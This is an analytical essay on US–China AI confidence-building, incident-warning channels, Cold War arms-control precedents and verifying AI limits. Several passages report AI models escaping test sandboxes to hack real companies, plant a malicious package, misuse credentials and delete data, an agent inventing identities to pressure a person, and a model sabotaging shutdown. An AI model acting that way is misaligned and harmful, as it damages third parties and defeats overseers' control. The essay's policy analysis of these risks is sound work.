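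On the American side, Bessent said on television the day after the Shenzhen meeting that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But he described the agreement inconsistently, applying it at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major" military operations. An AI system that picks targets for a single drone falls under the first description and perhaps not under the second.

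The Chinese account is vaguer. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xiong (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's view and does not mention an agreement on military decisions. As in September, the American government announced an agreement on AI that the Chinese account does not confirm.

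### Confidence-building or arms control

Lonergan, a scholar of international security, argued in early November that it is more useful to judge the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures than as arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, in the hope of preventing accidental or unintended escalation. In her view, the dialogue and the channel are not arms control because they would not restrain either country's work on AI or change the balance of power between them, and they come with no enforcement or verification.

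Her classification depends on a narrower definition of arms control than Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's, but it is a better guide to what to expect from the channel. The channel will have failed if an accident happens and one government learns about it from the news. If American and Chinese companies keep building more powerful models next year, that won't count as a failure, because nobody designed the channel to stop them.

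She sees the two governments as torn between the military advantages AI promises in intelligence, targeting and command, and the new dangers it brings as it enters the decision-making of two nuclear powers. Recent wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have shown some of the advantages. The dangers remain even if a person gives the final order, because an officer deciding whether to fire may be relying on a system that has misread a satellite image. A rule requiring human control would not correct that error, but a working channel would at least let the officer's government ask the other side what it was doing.

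The agreement that Bessent described two weeks after her article is harder to classify. It would ban letting machines launch major military operations, and agreed limits on how a state may use a weapon are arms control even in the narrow sense. But it would need a text that both governments acknowledged, and it would be very hard to check, because a command center with a person in the loop looks the same from outside as one without.

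### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China already have several emergency hotlines, but China often does not answer them. The two countries agreed to set up one between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defense ministries in 2008.

In May 1999 an American bomber, flying for NATO, hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States called it a mistake. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologize, but Jiang would not take the call for about a week. After the collision near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador in Beijing, a retired admiral with good Chinese contacts, spent hours trying to reach someone who could discuss the missing crew. On February 4, 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin asked to speak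 to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined. Its defense ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

These silences had different causes, and better equipment would not have helped in any of the cases. In 2001 Chinese officials may not have known what had happened, and few of them could have spoken before the leadership settled on a position. In 1999 and 2023 China refused to talk in order to show anger. In August 2022 it had likewise canceled several military dialogues because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. Chinese officers have also long suspected that crisis arrangements mainly make it safer for American ships and planes to operate close to China.

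Soviet leaders, by contrast, were often the first to use the hotline, and Soviet admirals kept attending the naval reviews in years when relations were bad, evidently because they thought the Soviet Union itself needed these channels.

The record is discouraging for the AI channel, but perhaps less so than it looks. Austin's call needed someone to pick up, whereas a written warning can do some good if the other side merely reads it. An angry government could refuse to talk and still learn that the attack on its port was an accident. This works only when the government responsible for the incident knows about it and is willing to report it. If China noticed strange activity first and asked whether an American model was behind it, it would need a reply from Washington, and vice versa.

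Running the channel through economic officials may also help. When China has broken off contacts over Taiwan or the balloon, it has usually cut military ones first. Bessent and He had been in regular touch all year. But the channel now has the same sponsors as a trade truce that expires on January 10, 2027. If the tariff talks collapse, either side might suspend the AI dialogue.

The two governments have at least noticed the problem with their military lines. In September they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, saw the working-level arrangements as an attempt to make good relations depend less on the two leaders personally. Kelly and colleagues likewise want Washington and Beijing to form a habit of talking before the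 first AI crisis. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline had such a habit because they exchanged test messages every hour. Without regular contact, neither side can find out before an emergency whether the other will answer.

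## Whether the conditions hold for AI

The incident channel requires the United States and China to give up very little, so it is a poor guide to what else they could agree on. The conditions that separated successful Cold War measures from failed ones are a better guide, and AI meets some of those conditions much better than others.

### Accidents with AI agents

Most of the successful Cold War measures dealt with a narrow danger that both governments feared. In 2026 American AI companies revealed a possible equivalent. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test of their hacking skills and targeted Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to get information they needed for their task.

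Nine days later, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described three more break-ins. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later found a fourth. In each case, it had given a model an exercise to find secret information on a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

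Meta reported a similar break-in on August 6, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Irregular, the security firm that ran the test, attributed it to a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. The same week, the British government's AI Security Institute said that an agent in one of its tests had invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described Google as one of the few AI labs that had not yet disclosed a lapse. Its Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May, also during a test by Irregular. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), they took no information.

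If one of the 15 systems that installed Claude's package had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its engineers would have found an American program using stolen credentials. They might well have blamed the US government. Xiao warns in *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing, that governments that distrust each other may mistake a malfunction for an attack. AI systems act so fast that officials have little time to find out which it was.

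The incidents also show how hard it would be to give a prompt warning. A government cannot warn its rival about an accident that the company responsible has not noticed or reported. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records before its July announcement and still missed a break-in from January, which it found in August. Google's case became public four months after it happened.

Even a warning issued quickly may give the wrong cause. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. A warning would therefore be more reliable if it described what had happened and left the explanation for later.

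American companies made all of these models. For now, China has more reason to want such warnings than to send them, but that could change as Chinese companies deploy more capable agents.

### Misuse and nuclear command

Both governments also say they want to keep powerful AI away from criminals and terrorists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and attempts at biological misuse.

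Some people who misuse AI, however, work for governments. In September 2025, hackers tried to spy on about 30 organizations using Anthropic's coding assistant, which did 80 to 90 percent of the work without direct human control, according to CircleID. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg 2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, attributes the hacking to a Chinese state-sponsored group and says about four of the intrusions succeeded. (The paper discloses that Claude wrote most of this part.) Washington can hardly expect Beijing to help stop hackers it sponsors. Both governments fear that terrorists will use AI, but they may not agree on what else counts as misuse.

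AI in nuclear command is a clearer common danger. Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested in 2026 that there might be more potential for agreement here than elsewhere in AI or in nuclear arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, but concern about military AI has already led to modest progress, such as the 2024 American and Chinese statement on human control over nuclear use.

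Governments find it easy to disavow machines that launch missiles on their own, but Perry World House notes that they have not yet made formal commitments. The institute also argues that an agreement could stay relevant for longer than the latest AI model, because armed forces take years to build a new technology into their training and routines. This answers the common objection that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last.

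### Relative power

Successful Cold War measures had little effect on the balance of power. A coded lock on a nuclear weapon, for instance, does not make the explosion bigger. The effect of an AI measure is harder to predict, because work on safety often makes systems more capable as well. For example, developers ask people to rate a model's answers and then train the model to give the kind they prefer. This makes the model better behaved but also more useful, including to an army.

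Both governments also treat leadership in AI as decisive. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Later that month, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg see as Beijing's attempt to write the rules.

Some argue that China favors limits because it is behind in the most advanced models and the chips that run them. A limit would tend to preserve the American lead if both sides obeyed it, but would help China catch up if only the United States did. Each government therefore has a reason to suspect the other's proposals. The Soviet Union was behind in nuclear weapons in 1946, and it rejected the Baruch Plan partly because the plan seemed designed to keep it behind.

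### Why AI is hard to verify

Jane Vaynman had worked with Andrew Coe on the theory of inspections. In 2023 she and Tristan Volpe extended it to dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so they looked for differences that make some technologies easier to control than others.

Researchers found two features of a technology that affect arms control. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use. If the two look alike, a rival needs closer inspection to catch a state that cheats. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is in use everywhere, inspectors will learn about much more than the weapon they came to check.

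| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreement possible, with little or no inspection |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel production: agreement possible, with close inspection | Satellites and cyber weapons: agreement very unlikely |

A technology can move from one category to another. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights, so a missile freeze would have required inspecting both programs. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from a few well-known sites. American intelligence could tell them apart, and U.S. negotiators stopped demanding inspections.

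Arms control in space became harder as the uses of satellites multiplied. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a vehicle that can approach a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that even trying to would require inspections that revealed too much.

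Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the worst position for arms control. The same system may plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and an inspector might have to examine its inner workings to find out which. Because companies and armed forces will use AI for so many things, that inspection could also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

This is a forecast, since AI was not among the 24 weapons technologies that Vaynman and Volpe studied. But those cases support it fairly well, because agreements failed for nearly all the technologies that were both hard to distinguish and widely used. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could agree on how to behave with such technologies without restricting who has them, as the US and Soviet navies did in 1972. But under such an agreement, a government may learn of a violation only after the damage is done.

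### Monitoring computing hardware

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this argument for AI in general but not for a project to build superintelligence. They expect such a project to need the largest data centers, which would be full of specialized chips and visible to satellites. Superintelligence would also have no role in the economy before it was built, so inspectors would have less to discover by accident. States could reduce the risk of such discoveries further by keeping the computers that train new models away from those that run military systems.

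Governments could start by monitoring the chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, so governments could record sales and check some shipments in person. Satellite images could show large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, governments would need inspectors, or devices that measure how much computation the chips do and protect the record from tampering.

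*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the technology for verifying AI agreements as still at an early stage. An inspector who counted chips in a data center might also learn how its security worked. Building a monitor into a chip could require detailed knowledge of the chip's design, though some proposals would avoid this with equipment that works regardless of the design. Such equipment would check compliance while limiting what inspectors learn, as the sensor at the Soviet factory gate did under the INF Treaty.

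Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or if better methods greatly reduced the computing needed. This deserved more than a footnote because developers regularly find ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a computing threshold that rules out a dangerous model one year may permit it the next. Missile silos were much easier to count because they stayed in place, and missiles could not be built with drastically less material.

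### Which safety methods rivals could share

The successful Cold War measures also exposed few secrets. Bucknall and colleagues compare four kinds of joint safety work and ask whether each could advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage. They rate researching verification and writing common procedures as easier than sharing infrastructure and testing jointly.

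Common procedures carry the least risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. Governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be before a company has to report it, and what the report should contain. American and Chinese officials need such an agreement for their channel anyway, and neither side would have to explain how any model works. The main danger is that each country will push for standards that favor its own companies.

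Research on verification could reveal more, especially about hardware. A partner could also hide a weakness in a jointly designed monitoring device and later use it to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues recommend publishing the design and paying outsiders to find its flaws. Two sides that distrust each other's engineers may still trust a device if thousands of outsiders have tried and failed to break it.

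Sharing computers for safety research is riskier because a partner could use them for other work. The risk of joint testing depends on what is being tested. Two countries could compare tests for false or biased answers with little risk, but a good test of whether a model can attack power stations may reveal which weaknesses the testers know about. It may also teach a rival how to get more out of its own models. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks.

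These ratings are the authors' judgments, but they agree with Jeffrey Ding's finding that the United States could share the idea of a coded lock far more easily than its details. American and Chinese scientists also have some experience working together. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have published more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country, though most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

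### The dispute over copied models

In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. It is common, and American companies use it on their own models, but some of them forbid customers to build competing models with it. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly trained on Western models' answers despite such rules.

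The dispute over distillation makes joint testing harder. A Chinese expert who tests an American model for dangerous abilities has to ask it many questions, and the answers could help to train a Chinese model. This adds little risk for models already on public sale, because anyone with an account can ask the same questions. American companies would probably refuse to allow such tests on unreleased models. Accusations of stolen warhead designs ended cooperation between American and Chinese weapons laboratories in the late 1990s, and the distillation dispute could easily end exchanges on AI safety.

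This problem affects incident warnings and shared definitions much less, because neither side has to give the other access to a model.

### Who would be the navy

Admirals Gorshkov and Zumwalt could order their captains to keep clear of each other. Who could give such an order for AI is less clear, since private companies build most of the advanced systems and may hire other companies to test them. When Meta's model broke into another company's system, the US government may have been no more able to stop it than Meta's customers were. Government involvement does not guarantee control either, because the British institute is a government body and it lost control of its own tests.

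One possible counterpart is the AI companies. Their engineers know the most about their models and would be the first to hear of an accident, but the companies compete with one another, may not want to admit failures, and cannot speak for their governments. Another is the government institutes that test AI, which have technical staff and some contact with companies but usually cannot order a company to stop. A national cyber defense agency could act quickly on a warning, though the same government's intelligence agencies may be attacking the country that sent it.

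Chinese authorities probably have more informal power over their companies than American authorities have over theirs, but even they would have trouble controlling open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the developer nor the government can recall them or see what most users do with them.

Military AI is the exception. Armed forces decide which systems go into nuclear command, and their officers must follow the rules they set, so the two militaries could deal with each other much as the navies did. This is perhaps the best argument for Perry World House's view that the nuclear field is promising. The institute also sees an advantage in AI's private origins. Companies publish some of their standards and testing methods, so an agreement could refer to these without revealing classified programs.

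### Shock, institutions and compensation

Three other conditions helped in at least some of the Cold War cases. One was a shock. The incidents of 2026 were a shock of sorts, and the United States proposed its warning channel within two months of the first disclosure, though nobody has shown that the incidents led to the proposal. The known damage was small, and most people outside the field could ignore it, whereas the Cuban missile crisis made the leaders of both superpowers fear for their countries.

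Cooperation was also easier when a security agency had something to gain from it. The Soviet navy gained standing from the Incidents at Sea agreement, and the Pentagon ran Nunn–Lugar. No agency has an obvious stake in an AI agreement yet, though generals might welcome a rule that keeps launch decisions in human hands, since it would preserve their own authority or their president's. A cyber defense agency might value early warnings.

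Compensating opponents matters mainly for larger measures. A limit on superintelligence could include a bargain like the one that won over the Joint Chiefs in 1963, because Katzke and Futerman's proposal would leave countries free to pursue a general lead in AI. Companies could keep selling today's systems, and armies could keep adopting them. But a company that has raised money on the promise of superintelligence would lose a great deal.

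### The argument that a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman base their case against a race to superintelligence on national interest. They start from two beliefs that supporters of a race usually hold: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They argue that anyone who holds these beliefs should fear the race for three reasons.

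The first is war, because a nuclear-armed state that expects to lose its deterrent may attack the other side's data centers before the AI project is finished. Secrecy would not solve the problem. A rival whose spies can get into the project can steal the results and keep up, but if security keeps them out, the rival has more reason to attack.

The second is losing control of the system. An advantage large enough to defeat every other military would probably require a sudden leap in ability, which would leave little time to develop new safeguards. A system that powerful could also defeat the military of the country that built it.

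The third is the concentration of power at home. Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over Congress and the courts as over Beijing. An American victory could therefore end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

In their view, these dangers turn the race into a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it believed the other would. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a government should hold back if *p* is greater than one in nine. With these payoffs, even quite poor verification could give a government enough confidence to hold back.

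The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that were worth 9 points, a government would need to think its rival at least as likely as not to show restraint before showing restraint itself. At 11 points, racing would be better whatever the rival did, so no amount of trust would be enough. Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree mainly about this number. Someone who expects the winner to keep control of the system and use it well will put it high, while someone who expects a war or an AI system that no one can control will put it very low.

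Nathan Sears reasoned that a threat to humanity must be a threat to every nation. Katzke and Futerman agree, but they point out that a government may face another threat that seems more likely. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build superintelligence. An appeal to humanity's survival would not change their minds, but good evidence that China was holding back might.

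The argument is strong against people who accept both starting beliefs. It is weaker if leaders in Washington and Beijing see AI mainly as a source of general economic and military strength, as Katzke and Futerman thought most American politicians did in 2024. Katzke and Futerman are also rather optimistic about trust, suggesting that rational governments would need verification mainly to get started, since neither would have a reason to cheat. But American and Soviet leaders both said they wanted a full test ban and still could not agree on a few inspections a year.

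### The argument that Beijing would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign agreements and break them. They argue that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies evade the rules. They cite China's record on trade agreements, German rearmament after the First World War and Soviet violations of arms control treaties. The Soviet biological weapons program is a serious precedent for their view because it grew after Moscow had signed a ban.

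They also think nobody could verify a limit on AI. The same model can draft a legal document or a fraudulent email, and an inspector counting equipment would see no difference. They argue that instead of negotiating, the United States and its allies should deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them, access to rented computing power and skilled people. They cite estimates that these advantages will lose half their value in five to ten years.

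This policy depends on some of the same monitoring that Dodge and Hochberg consider hopeless in a treaty. To deny China chips, American officials have to know where the chips go, and by Dodge and Hochberg's own account this works poorly now. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and at least 11 Chinese organizations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. If governments learned to track chips better, they could use the same methods to check an agreement. However, export controls can slow a rival even if some chips get through, whereas a few hidden data centers could defeat a ban.

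Their objection applies much less to an incident channel. If China stayed silent about an accident or sent a misleading warning, the United States would be little worse off than without a channel, provided it did not rely on the warnings alone. Dodge and Hochberg also worry about the technology itself. They describe a 2025 experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after researchers told it to allow the shutdown. Skeptics of arms control can evidently share the fear of losing control of AI and still reject any agreement to limit it.

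### A Chinese criticism of the race

Xiao makes a case much like Futerman's, though without using the word "securitization". Xiao argues that talk of an AI race makes speed the priority, makes sharing information about safety politically risky, and leads officials to see a rival's precautions as hostile moves. Xiao also thinks the race metaphor is misleading, since researchers, supply chains and freely available software still connect the two countries.

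Xiao takes the Cold War hotline as an example and proposes small steps rather than a grand bargain, such as exchanges on how to test models, exercises in which both sides practice responding to a system failure, talks about terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents when nobody is sure who caused them. Governments could take all of these steps while continuing to compete. The proposals are far from Futerman's moratorium and quite close to what the two governments agreed in September.

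One academic is not a reliable guide to what Chinese generals think. But the overlap with American proposals is useful, because the two sides can discuss definitions and accidents without first agreeing on who is to blame for the rivalry.

### Candidate measures

The table scores six possible measures on six conditions, counting "yes" as one point and "partly" as half a point. It leaves out recent shocks, which are the same for all six measures, and compensation, which matters mainly for the limit on development.

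| Measure | Narrow shared hazard | Little effect on relative power | Checkable, or no checks needed | Few secrets exposed | A security agency gains | Counterpart can control the hazard | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings with agreed definitions | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly | 5 |
| Formal pledge of human control over nuclear launch | yes | yes | partly | yes | partly | yes | 5 |
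| Joint research on verification | partly | yes | yes | partly | partly | partly | 4 |
| Rules for AI in nuclear warning and targeting | yes | partly | no | partly | partly | yes | 3.5 |
| Joint tests for dangerous abilities | yes | partly | partly | no | partly | partly | 3 |
| Verified limit on developing the most advanced AI | partly | no | partly | no | no | partly | 1.5 |

The scores are judgments, and adding them up gives every condition equal weight. The Cold War cases suggest that secrets and relative power matter most. Counting only those conditions would still put the same two measures at the top and the limit on development at the bottom.

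Incident warnings fit the conditions well because they are useful without inspectors and can leave out how a model works, but they depend on a company to notice the accident and report it. A pledge to leave nuclear launch decisions to a person doesn't depend on companies, because the armed forces control the systems, but outsiders can't easily check that a person makes the decision. Each government can still keep the pledge for its own reasons, since a leader who wants to stay in charge has little reason to hand the decision to a machine.

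Rules for the systems that detect an attack or suggest targets would probably do more good than the pledge, because they would cover the errors that could mislead a human commander. These rules score lower because the systems may give a military advantage and are among a country's most secret. The two governments could begin by describing how they test the systems, without revealing the results.

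Of the measures in the table, a verified limit on development meets the conditions least well, though it is the only one aimed directly at the danger that most worries Futerman and Sears. Satellite monitoring improved the chances of limits on missiles between 1964 and 1972, and a reliable way to measure what AI chips are doing might do the same for a limit on AI development. That is a good reason to start joint research on verification before either government wants a limit. The two governments would still have to agree on who should be ahead when the limit takes effect.
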